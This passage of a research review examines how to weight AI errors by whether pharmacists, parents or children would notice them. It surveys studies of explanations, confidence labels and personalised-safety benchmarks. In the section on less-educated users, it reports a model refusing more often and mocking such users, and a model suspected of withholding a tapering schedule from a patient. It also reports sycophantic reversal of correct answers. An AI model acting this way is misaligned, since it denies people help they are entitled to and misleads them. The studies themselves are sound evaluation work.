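Without explanations or links, Theta's users rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links made people reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the improvement on wrong answers.

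The participants knew little about the questions, so links can help people without much knowledge. But 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. Some of that difference may be because careful people are more likely to click. The linked pages were also real and relevant. A model that invents sources could make errors harder to notice, just as many of the girls in Solyst's study found it hard to notice that the list of papers was false.

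Asking the model again is a poor substitute for checking a source. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT, then had them repeat their tasks with follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why it might be wrong. People kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19.

In the experiment with articles, people who read AI explanations caught about 41% of the errors, compared with about 74% for people who had the full article, yet they were just as confident in their judgements. They also accepted almost every right answer, so the explanations made them more trusting in general. However, the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, and told participants that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct. A model asked to give the case for and against an answer might mislead people less.

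With the three paragraphs, people took 33 seconds on average to reach a correct judgement, compared with 46 with the full article. They rejected slightly more wrong answers but also slightly more right ones, so they were probably more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For lists and summaries, people were most accurate with the full article, perhaps because the evidence was spread across it.

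These results are the best support for the alternative to weighting. Members of the public caught roughly three-quarters of the errors when they had the original text, far more than the 15% that Li's learners reported. But Irons's participants only had to check for errors, and the articles were written for general readers. A parent who has to search a technical leaflet while a child cries will probably catch fewer errors.

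### Errors visible in the explanation

A contradiction in an explanation can help readers notice that the answer is wrong. Theta's reply about Brazil put the country's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but gave the two populations as about 213 million and 430 million. Kim's participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. Most people still followed the wrong answer, even though checking it took only simple arithmetic. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, and all three supported wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also make people reject right answers.

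In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared how often people notice different kinds of error. Each of 800 people read a model's reasoning about a moral situation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. Of those shown a contradiction, 69.0% reported an error, as did 66.3% of those shown an invented detail but only 39.4% of those shown reasoning with a missing step. Among people shown sound reasoning, 15.5% also reported an error, so some of the correct reports were probably guesses. Confident wording made people less likely to notice errors but had little effect on how much they said they trusted the model.

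Showing a model's reasoning may therefore help readers catch contradictions, but it does much less for omissions. This is a serious limit for medical advice, since omissions made up most of the severe errors in Wu's tests. A parent reading an explanation of a dose can't tell that it should also have said how long to wait before the next one. A checklist like the scientists' of what every dosing answer must include would probably work better.

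### Saying how sure the model is

A model's internal probabilities can contain information about its mistakes that its wording doesn't convey. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured this gap in three older models. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence would be higher for the right one about 75–78% of the time. The confidence of people who read the models' explanations would be higher for the right one only 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

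The researchers then showed other participants answers that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When the phrase matched the model's confidence, people gave better estimates of its accuracy and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The comparison is slightly artificial because participants saw all three levels of certainty regardless of the model's confidence, and the researchers selected the matching cases afterwards.

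The better judgements did not lead to better answers. The wording raised participants' notice rate, but on the multiple-choice questions they could use only the model's reply and their own knowledge, and most knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a correct one. The same wording might prevent more harm in ordinary use, where a parent who reads "I am not sure" about a dose can ring a pharmacist. It can't help when the model is confidently wrong, and the absence of any stated doubt may make matters worse by giving the parent another reason to believe the answer.

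People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no better at judging the model's answers. So novices may not be at a great disadvantage in using these phrases, but self-ratings are a weak measure of knowledge, and the researchers didn't compare novices with real experts.

More detail about uncertainty can backfire. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people hard medical questions with answers from a model that was wrong half the time. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some a score for each step of the argument, and others uncertain words highlighted in red. Highlighting words made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, so there is no sign that they helped people with little medical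 knowledge catch errors.

People may also misunderstand what a confidence score measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users about scores such as 85% in *When Should I Trust This?* Some took the number to be the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

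In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that labels showing confidence or sources slightly changed how people saw a response, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether it was correct. That disappearance matters less for parents who never find out that a dose was wrong, because they act on their first impression. But the experiment measured impressions, so it doesn't show that the labels helped anyone catch an error. Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers, which fits the pattern of general distrust.

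A chatbot that always sounds unsure is even more likely to have this effect. Li and colleagues tested one with learners in their second experiment. It made learners adopt wrong answers less often but had mixed effects on how much they learned. Expressing the same doubt about every answer doesn't help learners tell which ones are wrong, unless it prompts them to check elsewhere. The mixed results may mean that some learners also ignored good explanations and so lost part of the help they came for.

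### Shorter answers

The less wordy chatbot helped Li's learners catch logical errors, but they did not turn to other resources more often. Brevity would therefore do little to help a beginner notice a false statement that is logically sound. For example, a parent who asks about a dose and is told "two teaspoonfuls" has a very short answer but almost nothing in it to check.

In Steyvers's experiments, longer explanations made people more confident in the model without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Shortening explanations may therefore mainly reduce unjustified trust. This could protect novices, but they would also trust correct answers less.

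Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, suggest that answers can also be too short. They asked 24 professionals to judge a model's answers to reasoning problems. The estimated chance of catching a wrong answer was 54% for medium-length answers, 25% for short ones and 31% for long ones. People also accepted right answers slightly more often at medium length, so they seem to have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But only seven answers were wrong, and each problem came with an answer of only one length, so the medium-length errors may have been easier to spot for reasons other than length.

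### How much credit an aid should earn

Weighting and aids work together if the weight is based on the notice rate measured with the aids in place. The dosing chart in the first example would lower the parent's weight from 0.865 to 0.46. A developer could then improve its score by making errors easier to catch as well as by making fewer of them. The same rule would also apply to a model trained to write answers that are easier to check.

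The measurement has to include people who ignore the aid. Suppose parents who open a link catch 80% of errors and the rest still catch 15%. If 39% of parents open it, roughly the share of Kim's participants who ever opened one, the overall notice rate is about 40% and the residual harm is 64. A developer who tested only parents who opened the link would report a residual harm of 28. Testers should also record how many right answers people reject, and deduct the resulting harm from the credit the developer gets for the aid. Otherwise a developer could earn credit by putting a frightening warning on everything.

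An aid can help everyone and still widen the relative gap between audiences. If the chart raised the pharmacist's notice rate from 90% to 98% and the parent's from 15% to 30%, their residual harms would fall to 6.9 and 73. Both would be safer, but the parent's weight would be almost 11 times the pharmacist's, up from six. An evaluator looking only at this ratio might think the chart had made things worse for parents. Comparing each audience's residual harm before and after would avoid this mistake.

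Aids for noticing errors also leave readers with checking that the developer could sometimes do instead. In Dulleck's experiments, liability protected buyers better than the ability to check did. Likewise, a developer who knows that a model gives a wrong dose should correct it, even if the answer links to a chart.

An aid should also get credit only for the audience it was tested on. The results from Kim and Irons come from adults who could read the sources, so they are weak evidence about a ten-year-old who may take a link as proof that the answer is right. Until somebody tests an aid with children of that age, the weight given to failures that affect them should be based on how often they notice errors without it.

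## Knowing who the audience is

A model often has to guess who is asking from the question alone. "How much infant paracetamol for a 12 kg child?" could come from a pharmacist, a parent or a ten-year-old. A tester can score the same answer separately for each of them.

### The same answer, graded for different people

Kempermann and colleagues tested how much a grade changes when the grader has information about the user. They collected Reddit posts asking for advice on health and money, and used a language model to turn them into questions that anyone might ask. There were six questions for each of eight themes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them with no information about the user.

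People with postgraduate degrees who said they worked in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. They described the risks bad advice posed to each client, then filled in 14 details such as income and debt. The researchers kept three profiles at each vulnerability level for every theme.

OpenAI's model o3 then graded the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely and how severe any harm was and whether the answer had adequate safeguards. It graded each answer once for a generic user and again for particular clients.

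The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user. They scored 5 or 6 for the least vulnerable clients but 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for the most vulnerable. For the clients in between, the score fell to 4 on health and hardly changed on finance. All three models showed this pattern.

Users might avoid the problem by mentioning their circumstances, so a second study added one, three or five of a client's details to the question and collected new answers. Professionals ranked the details by how much they mattered for safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models for each theme ranked them by how likely they were to mention them. The two groups' top five lists shared 4.5 details on average for health and 3.75 for finance. With the added details, scores for the most vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, about a point below the score for a generic user. The users were also predicting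 their own behaviour, and may mention less in practice, for example while looking after a sick child.

Both studies used a single judge, and nobody checked its grades against those of human experts. Kempermann and colleagues trust the direction of the change more than its size. A judge might mark an answer down whenever it reads about hardship, even if the hardship is irrelevant to the question. The scores didn't fall for the least vulnerable clients, so adding a profile doesn't by itself explain the drop. Giving the judge the wrong person's profile would be a stronger check.

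In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator compared answers written with and without the user's profile. It preferred the answer written without the profile in 62.5% of comparisons when it couldn't see the profile, and in 54.8% when it could. Showing it a scrambled profile produced 43% of that drop, so part of the drop had nothing to do with the real user.

Even if the drop from 5 to 3 is accurate, it doesn't measure how well people notice errors. The indebted bookkeeper would count as vulnerable even though she spots most bad tips. Some answers may also have been sound for most people but left out something a particular client needed, such as how to deal with debt before starting to save. So the grades alone aren't enough to weight failures by whether the audience can notice them.

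### Benchmarks that include the user

Two larger benchmarks also judge safety for a particular user. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) introduced U-SafeBench, which has 157 user profiles describing medical conditions and criminal records. It pairs them with 1,507 requests that would be harmless from most people but risky from that user, such as an order for beer from someone who is pregnant. The safety score measures how often a model refuses these requests. The helpfulness score measures how often it fulfills another 429 requests from users without the relevant condition or record.

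The 18 models refused only 18.6% of the risky requests on average and fulfilled 81.6% of the harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest safety score, 63.8%, but turned down about three in ten harmless requests. These models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

U-SafeBench tests whether a model refuses requests that are risky for a particular user, so it can mark a correct answer as unsafe. If someone with an eating disorder asks how long a person can go without food, an accurate reply may be dangerous, but it contains no error for the user to notice. The benchmark doesn't measure how readily that user catches mistakes, which is a separate problem.

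*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced PENGUIN, a set of 14,000 scenarios about subjects such as health, money and relationships. Each comes with up to ten facts about the user, including age, profession and emotional state. GPT-4o grades each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it responds to the user's risks, how much empathy it shows and how well it fits the user's circumstances, and the final score is the average of the three grades. On 350 cases, GPT-4o's scores correlated closely with people's (0.92, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

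Six models averaged 2.79 when given only the question and 4.00 when also given the user's details. But an answer with 5 for empathy, 5 for fit and 2 for risk would also average 4.00, so a kind, well-tailored reply could score well despite containing a wrong dose.

The improvement is larger than in Kempermann's second study. PENGUIN's models were given more information about the user, including emotional state and mental health, which raised scores most when the researchers supplied one fact at a time. Two of the three grades also directly reward an answer for responding to such details. Few people volunteer this much. Only 0.4% of the Reddit posts that Wu, Sun and colleagues searched revealed at least seven of the ten facts.

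Neither benchmark measures notice rates, because nobody who fits the profiles reads the answers and tries to use them.

### Choosing an audience

The simplest choice is the audience the developer intends. A hospital that buys an assistant for its pharmacists can reasonably test it with pharmacists. This works badly for a general assistant, whose developer could overstate how many of its users are professionals.

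A tester can use the actual mix of users, estimated from surveys or usage records. Each kind of question needs its own estimate, since pharmacists may send many of the questions about rare drug interactions and almost none about homework.

However, an average over the actual mix can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose 10,000 people ask an assistant about children's doses, and an update cuts its error rate for adults from 2% to 1%. The update also makes the assistant worse at reading short, misspelt questions, so its error rate for children rises from 2% to 10%. The residual harm per error is the same as before for pharmacists (14.5) and parents (86.5). For children it is 98, because they notice 4% of errors and can correct half of those. All these figures are invented.

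| Reader | Questions | Errors before | Errors after | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | 6,000 | 120 | 60 | 1,740 | 870 |
| Parents | 3,800 | 76 | 38 | 6,574 | 3,287 |
| Children | 200 | 4 | 20 | 392 | 1,960 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 200 | 118 | 8,706 | 6,117 |

Total harm falls by 30%, and the unweighted error count falls too, but the harm to children is five times as great. Giving a heavy weight to each error in an answer to a child doesn't reveal this, because children send only 2% of the questions.

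Testing for the least able likely user would reveal it at once. But a developer who looked only at children would reject an update that prevents 4,157 points of harm to adults and adds 1,568 to children. "Likely" also needs a cutoff, since a child could occasionally ask almost any question. A tester might include every group that sends at least 1% of questions of a given kind.

The best choice for a general assistant is probably to calculate the total from the actual mix of users and also limit the harm to each group. In the example, the update would exceed the limit for children, so the developer would have to fix the problem with short questions before releasing it. The developer could release the update to adults straight away only if it could tell which users were children.

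### Guessing from the conversation

Models are poor at judging a user's expertise from a single question. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) gave GPT-4o questions from two sets of exams, five times each, and had it place the user on a five-level scale from novice to expert or answer "unknown". When they simply asked for a rating, agreement between the runs was 0.41 on one set and 0.31 on the other, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the second set, the model answered "unknown" 83% of the time.

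This measures consistency, not accuracy, since a model could make the same wrong guess every time. Exam questions are an especially hard test because their wording reveals little about the person asking. Ordinary questions can mislead too, since anyone can paste a jargon-filled question from a website, as Cao and Huang point out.

A guess about the audience can also go out of date within a conversation. Participants in *ExPerT* (2026), a study of tailoring answers to users' expertise, rated their own knowledge differently from one subtopic to the next, and some lowered their rating when they met an unfamiliar concept. A label such as "expert in medicine" would not reflect these changes.

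Asking the user works better than guessing. Cao and Huang's system asked an average of 1.2 questions and estimated expertise almost three times as accurately as existing methods. It learned what to ask by training on simulated users, and real people may answer less fully. In tests on PENGUIN, a system that asked an average of about 2.7 questions raised safety scores by up to 31.6%.

When a user asks about a dose, asking whether they have the bottle to hand may be more useful than asking how much they know about medicine. Many people misjudge their own knowledge, but most can say whether they have the label in front of them. Their reply also shows whether they can check the model's answer against the label.

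If the model still has to guess, mistaking a parent for a pharmacist is worse than the reverse. The model would give a failure affecting the parent about a sixth of the weight it should have, and the parent might get a terse answer that is hard to check. A pharmacist mistaken for a parent mostly loses time reading an explanation. But treating everyone as a novice could also leave out technical details that experts need.

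Telling a model about the user can also make its answers worse. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), putting a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement with the user by about 7 percentage points. The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) found that adding user profiles changed scores on a test of emotional understanding in 11 of 15 models, almost always for the worse. Several of the better models also did worse with profiles of disadvantaged users than with profiles of wealthy, well-connected users.

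These results seem to contradict PENGUIN, where profiles raised scores substantially. PENGUIN's results probably differ because it rewards empathy and tailoring, while the other tests penalise a model for agreeing when it shouldn't or choosing the wrong answer. The same profile could make an answer both kinder and less accurate. A tester can avoid this risk by giving the profile only to the judge, as Kempermann and colleagues did in their first study.

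### Worse answers for people who seem less educated

Some models have given poorer answers to people who seemed less educated or less fluent in English. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) put a short biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, all now old.

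Claude answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly when it was given no biography of the user. In one comparison, its accuracy fell to 91.7% when the biography described an American with little education and to 69.3% when it described an Iranian with little education. Its accuracy was 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian, so most of the drop came from the combination of nationality and little education. GPT-4 stayed within a percentage point of its usual score in the same comparison.

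Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read its refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of them. In one refusal, Claude told the user that a question seemed outside their experience in "your small village".

This is a serious objection to training on the weighted penalty. Unless training also penalizes refusals, a heavier penalty for misleading novices would add to the pressure that Gringras suspects made Claude Opus withhold a tapering schedule from a patient. But the problem is probably smaller than the biographies make it look. GPT-4 wrote many of them after the researchers asked for someone "very uneducated", and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot that way.

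A model can respond to the user's background even when the prompt doesn't describe it. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 models the same writing requests in more and less fluent English. The quality of the answer rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale for each point a request gained on a four-point scale for one aspect of fluency. Spelling mistakes in the request rarely appeared in the answer, but weak vocabulary and organisation carried over. The effect of each aspect is small, and language models both wrote the requests and graded the answers. The effect would still disadvantage people who use a model to make up for limited English.

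Treating someone as uneducated can also make an error harder to correct. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* describes an experiment that altered an old model's internal estimate of the user's education, then had the user dispute its answers to school maths problems. When the user was right, the model accepted 99.5% of corrections from "educated" users and 64% from "uneducated" ones. So even novices who notice a mistake may be less likely to get it corrected, at least if they depend on the chatbot to do it. When the user was wrong, the same bias protected "uneducated" users, because the model gave up a correct answer 39% of the time for them and 97% of the time for "educated" users.

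Results from a recent test of newer models are more mixed. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models how to quit smoking. They introduced the user in 12 ways, with ages from 16 to 68 and different levels of expertise, and counted how many of seven kinds of fact each answer contained. Five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer kinds of fact than novices. Claude Sonnet averaged 4.17 for novices and 2.74 for experts.

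All six models also told novices more often than experts to talk to a doctor or another authority. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this in 69% of its answers to novices and 26% of its answers to experts. This doesn't necessarily mean novices got worse service, because they may need that advice more, and the count included any answer with a phrase such as "talk to your doctor", even if it also answered the question.

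GPT-5.5 named prescription medicines for quitting in 22% of its answers to 16-year-olds and 88% of its answers to 40-year-olds. Some caution with teenagers is reasonable, since US regulators have not approved these medicines for adolescents. But a model can name a medicine and explain why it isn't a first choice at 16, and the automatic count didn't distinguish warnings from recommendations. The characters also differed in occupation and smoking history, so the study can't isolate the effect of age or expertise.

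Yousefi and colleagues then told the models to give everyone the same core facts and vary only things like tone and vocabulary, an instruction they call a *factual floor*. It reduced the differences between age groups in how often models named the medicines by 25 to 62 percentage points. But Grok 4.3's answers became much shorter, and the number of facts in them dropped from 6.14 to 5.53, excluding pregnancy questions. The researchers recommend a floor that takes age into account, because the same medical advice isn't right for everyone.

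A factual floor, meaning a set of facts that every user gets, is a good safeguard against patronising answers. Everyone who asks about paracetamol would get the dose, the daily limit and the wait between doses. A parent might also see the arithmetic step by step, and a child might be told clearly to fetch an adult. Testers could check every version for these facts, so a developer couldn't improve its score by telling novices less.

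### How ChatGPT handles likely minors

OpenAI already changes how ChatGPT treats people it believes are under 18. It began introducing age estimates for its consumer plans in January 2026, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety* lists evidence the system uses, including how long an account has existed, when the person is usually active, how they use it and any age they have given.

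In August, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a separate version with stronger protections and more parental controls. OpenAI places users in it automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the estimate can change, so someone using the adult version may move to the teen one. Adults can have the protections removed by verifying their age through the company Persona.

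When the system is unsure, it errs on the side of caution, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's New Age Radar*. This inevitably puts some adults in the teen version, where they may be a large share of users. Suppose a system flags 90% of minors and 5% of adults. If 200 of 10,000 users are minors, it will flag 180 minors and 490 adults, so almost three-quarters of those flagged will be adults. These rates are invented, and the share of adults would be smaller if more users were minors.

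Adults who are mistaken for minors have to give up more personal information to correct the mistake. Estimating age from behaviour also means analysing how everyone uses the product, including people who would rather not reveal their age. Testers can avoid most of these privacy problems by recruiting volunteers or using invented profiles. Loss of privacy is therefore a much stronger objection to adjusting answers for each user than to weighting a benchmark.

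The protections also have a different purpose from audience-aware weighting. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* lists limits on graphic violence, sexual role-play, depictions of self-harm and content about extreme beauty standards. These limits wouldn't stop ChatGPT from giving a wrong dose of paracetamol. OpenAI says the teen version should also help users think critically, which might raise their notice rate, but testers would have to measure this.

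Age estimates are also likely to miss some of the youngest readers, because they apply to the account, not the person using it. A ten-year-old who borrows a parent's phone to ask about a little brother's fever will probably get the answer meant for the parent.

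## Scoring a benchmark with the audience in view

A benchmark avoids the problem of the borrowed phone, because the tester decides who reads each answer. Scoring one by audience takes five steps:

1. Sort the model's errors into kinds, such as wrong doses, missing warnings and invented sources.
2. Rate how much harm each error would do if someone acted on it and nobody stepped in.
3. Show errors of each kind to a panel from each audience, and record how many they notice and how many they correct.
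4. For each audience, multiply each error's severity by the share of such errors that gets through, and add up the results.
5. Publish the totals beside plain accuracy, along with the rates behind them.

The second step matters because most errors are mild. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a pilot study of 356 AI-drafted clinical notes. Of these, 18% left something out and 11.5% contained something made up, but only 5.3% had an error that could do serious or imminent harm if uncorrected. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examines AI summaries of 100 emergency visits and reports that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. An average can hide a rare dangerous error, so the tester has to rate each error separately.

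For the third step, the tester needs errors in known places, and planting them is the simplest way to get them. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) uses a design that would also work with people. Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs of AI agents working in a simulated hospital record system, made 416 copies with one fault each, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped blood test, and asked six LLM judges whether each run was safe. A judge's score was the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share it flagged of the correct runs they were copied from.

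When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty ones. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives a score of roughly zero, but a tester who had shown them only faulty runs would have credited them with catching more than half.

With a human panel, half of the parents could see an answer with the right dose, and the other half could see the same answer with the overdose. If 60% rejected the overdose and 45% rejected the right dose, the error itself would account for only 15 of the 60 points. The harm calculation should still use the full 60%, and the 45% who rejected the right dose should be counted as a separate loss.

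Clumsily planted errors are too easy to find. When changing a dose that the agent's final answer also mentioned, Ghafouri changed the answer to match, so that no contradiction would reveal the error. The panel should also use the answers, for example to measure out a dose, rather than only mark them right or wrong.

### Two models and two audiences

In this example with invented numbers, two models each answer 100 questions about medicines. Model A makes 10 errors and model B makes 6, all equally severe. Novices notice 80% of A's errors, which are mostly absurd, but only 10% of B's, which are plausible. Experts notice 95% of each model's errors. Everyone who notices an error corrects it.

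| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 94% |
| Errors novices miss | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Errors novices notice | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Errors experts miss | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Errors experts notice | 9.5 | 5.7 |

Model A is safer for novices, and model B is safer for experts. Choosing by accuracy alone would give novices B, which misleads them 2.7 times as often as A. For a mixed audience, A leaves fewer missed errors if novices send more than one in 18 of the questions. But if each of A's errors did three times as much harm as each of B's, B would be safer for novices, leaving them with 5.4 units of harm compared with 6.0 for A.

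Noticed errors also do some harm. If each does a tenth as much as a missed error, the total harm to novices equals that of 2.8 missed errors from A and about 5.5 from B, so A is still safer. The two models tie when a noticed error does 46% as much harm as a missed one. Ringing a pharmacist about a doubtful dose is much less than half as bad as an overdose, so A should remain safer for novices when errors are dangerous. The ranking could easily reverse for slips in a homework answer. For experts, B is better however much harm a noticed error does, because it gives them fewer errors of both kinds.

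The same calculation covers people who notice an error but can't correct it. Such an error does its full harm, so A loses its lead if novices leave more than 46% of the errors they notice uncorrected.

The panel also has to be large enough to tell the models apart. With 100 independent judgements of each model's errors, the novices' results would put A between about 1.2 and 2.8 missed errors and B between about 5.0 and 5.8, so the ranges would not overlap. The experts' ranges would overlap almost completely. Telling 0.5 missed errors from 0.3 would take more than 600 judgements per model, and more still if each expert judged several errors. With fewer, a tester should report that the models are about equally safe for experts.

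### Experts who rate how easy an error is to spot

The closest existing method is in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026), which adapts an engineering method to discharge summaries, the documents that hospitals write when patients leave. A panel of eight experts listed 14 kinds of failure. Reviewers then looked for these in 36 summaries, which an open model had written from the records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals. They used five-point scales for how often a failure occurs, how severe it is and how easy it is to detect.

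The reviewers worked independently in two rounds and agreed more in the second. Their agreement was good on severity and detectability, and moderate to substantial on the type of failure. Few researchers do this kind of analysis. The review *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* found that only six studies, a fifth of those it covered, analysed failures, and only one examined the risk to patients.

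Good agreement shows that reviewers can use the scale consistently, but they may still be wrong about readers. Nobody tested whether a busy family doctor or a patient would spot the errors that the reviewers thought obvious. People who know the right answer tend to find it hard to imagine not knowing it, so two experts can agree and both misjudge what readers would notice. In the example, an expert who guessed that novices would notice 70% of B's errors would expect them to miss 1.8 and would wrongly rank B ahead of A.

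A tester can keep the experts' ratings but check them against what novices notice. Novices would read a sample of each kind of error, and the tester would compare the errors they caught with the experts' predictions. Where a prediction is wrong, the tester would replace it with the rate at which novices caught that kind of error. Bednarczyk's 14 kinds of error are few enough to make this practical.

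### Errors that a reader could repair

The standard score for software that converts images of text into text is the character error rate (CER), the number of wrong characters divided by the length of the text. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) points out that this score treats "strategicallv" as just as bad as "ACFD" for AGFD, the name of an agency. Readers can correct the first without thinking, but the second looks like a real acronym.

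Their severity-weighted version charges each wrong character between 0 and 1. An LLM judge reads the correct and incorrect text and places the error on a scale from 0, for a cosmetic change, to 4, for a false statement that reads perfectly. The charge uses the probability *p* that the judge gives to each level:

*Charge = (1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄) ÷ 4*

If the judge is evenly split between levels 1 and 2, the penalty is 0.375. One 35-character line had six errors, an ordinary error rate of 17.1%. Their penalties totaled 1.90, for a weighted error rate of 5.4%.

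Nguyen and Zang call the penalty for an error its severity, but the penalty is closer to the chance that a reader misses the error and has little to do with harm. The judge's instructions are to ignore the size of a change and consider only whether a reader could recover the original. Changing a meeting from 3pm to 8pm gets the highest level, and so would changing a dose of medicine from 1.5 ml to 15 ml if nothing else in the sentence revealed the error. A tester would still have to multiply the penalty by the harm.

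Readers of three languages rated about 85 errors each way. Their ratings correlated well with the judge's penalties in English (0.81) and Chinese (0.82), and less well in Vietnamese (0.66). The penalties were also useful for deciding which errors to check first. Checking the tenth of errors with the highest penalties would catch 81–92% of the damage caught by checking the tenth that readers rated worst.

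For whole transcriptions, though, a plain error rate that ignored spaces, capitals and punctuation matched readers' ratings at least as well as the weighted rate. In English, its correlation with the ratings was 0.93, against 0.89 for the weighted rate. The weighted rate did better in English on pairs of transcriptions that it ranked differently from the raw error rate. Readers agreed with it on 71% of those pairs and with the plain rate on 58%. In Vietnamese there was no difference. Nguyen and Zang recommend keeping the plain rate as the main score and using the weighted one to choose between close competitors, which is a good argument for publishing both kinds of score for AI assistants.

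Their readers saw the correct text beside the incorrect text, with the error marked, so they were estimating how easily someone would notice it, much like Bednarczyk's reviewers. The scale also doesn't distinguish between readers, though an employee of the agency would spot "ACFD" immediately and others might not.

### Judges that stand in for people

LLM judges could both grade severity and imitate readers in this procedure. They are better suited to grading, but even there their rankings of the worst errors can differ from people's. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), Sun, Chen and colleagues had 25 students and several models score descriptions of pictures from 0 to 100. Each description contained one error about a person's age, gender, clothing colour or clothing type.

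The students scored descriptions with a wrong colour about 16 points lower than those with a wrong age. GPT-4o scored the two about the same. Only one model, Doubao, ranked the four kinds of error in the same order as the students. People don't entirely agree either, since the students thought gender errors were the worst, while participants in an earlier experiment thought colour errors were.

These models are now old, and getting a shirt's colour wrong harms nobody. Different instructions may also explain the contrast with Nguyen and Zang's high correlations. Their judge and readers learned the same written scale, while Sun's models had to give a general score for quality. A tester should therefore write the scale down and compare the judge's scores with people's separately for each kind of error, because a good overall correlation could hide one kind that the judge consistently treats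 as harmless.

Imitating a reader is harder. Ghafouri's judges flagged faulty runs 75 percentage points more often than correct ones when they could see the agent's actions, its reasoning and the patient's records. When they saw only the final answer, they flagged both equally often. A parent sees only the answer, so a judge with all that evidence is a poor substitute for one. Taking the evidence away doesn't solve this, because there is no reason to expect the judge to doubt the same things a parent would.

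Judges also miss faults. MedGemma, a model with medical training, passed four of the nine tenfold overdoses that the other five judges all caught. In nine of 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri read, the judge passed the run despite writing in its explanation that a reported value contradicted the record. Ghafouri also cites research in which judges of AI-written clinical notes did little better than chance at finding omissions. Fixed rules can catch some of the faults that judges miss. A majority of the judges caught 87% of the planted faults, and adding a rule-based checker raised this to 97%.

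So judges should do the grading, with rules to help them, while a panel of people shows which errors the audience notices. Simulated people shouldn't replace that panel altogether, because Bean's simulated patients did better than real ones and varied less. If a tester can't afford a human panel for every kind of error, a simulated panel is acceptable only for the kinds where it has already matched a human one.

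### HealthBench and its successors

The best-known benchmark that takes the reader into account is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped build it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing HealthBench*. The physicians wrote 48,562 marking criteria, some of which check whether an answer suits the user's expertise, for example by giving a nurse technical detail but using plain words for a parent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 marked the answers and agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

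As with PENGUIN, a well-tailored answer could still earn points for fit while recommending an overdose. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, describes HealthBench's scoring as compensatory, meaning strengths on some criteria can offset failures on others. It also reports that HealthBench's documentation doesn't give the split between professional and lay conversations. Without that split, nobody can calculate a separate score for each audience. *ClinConsensus* labels its own cases by audience, and 1,496 of them (about 60%) address professionals.

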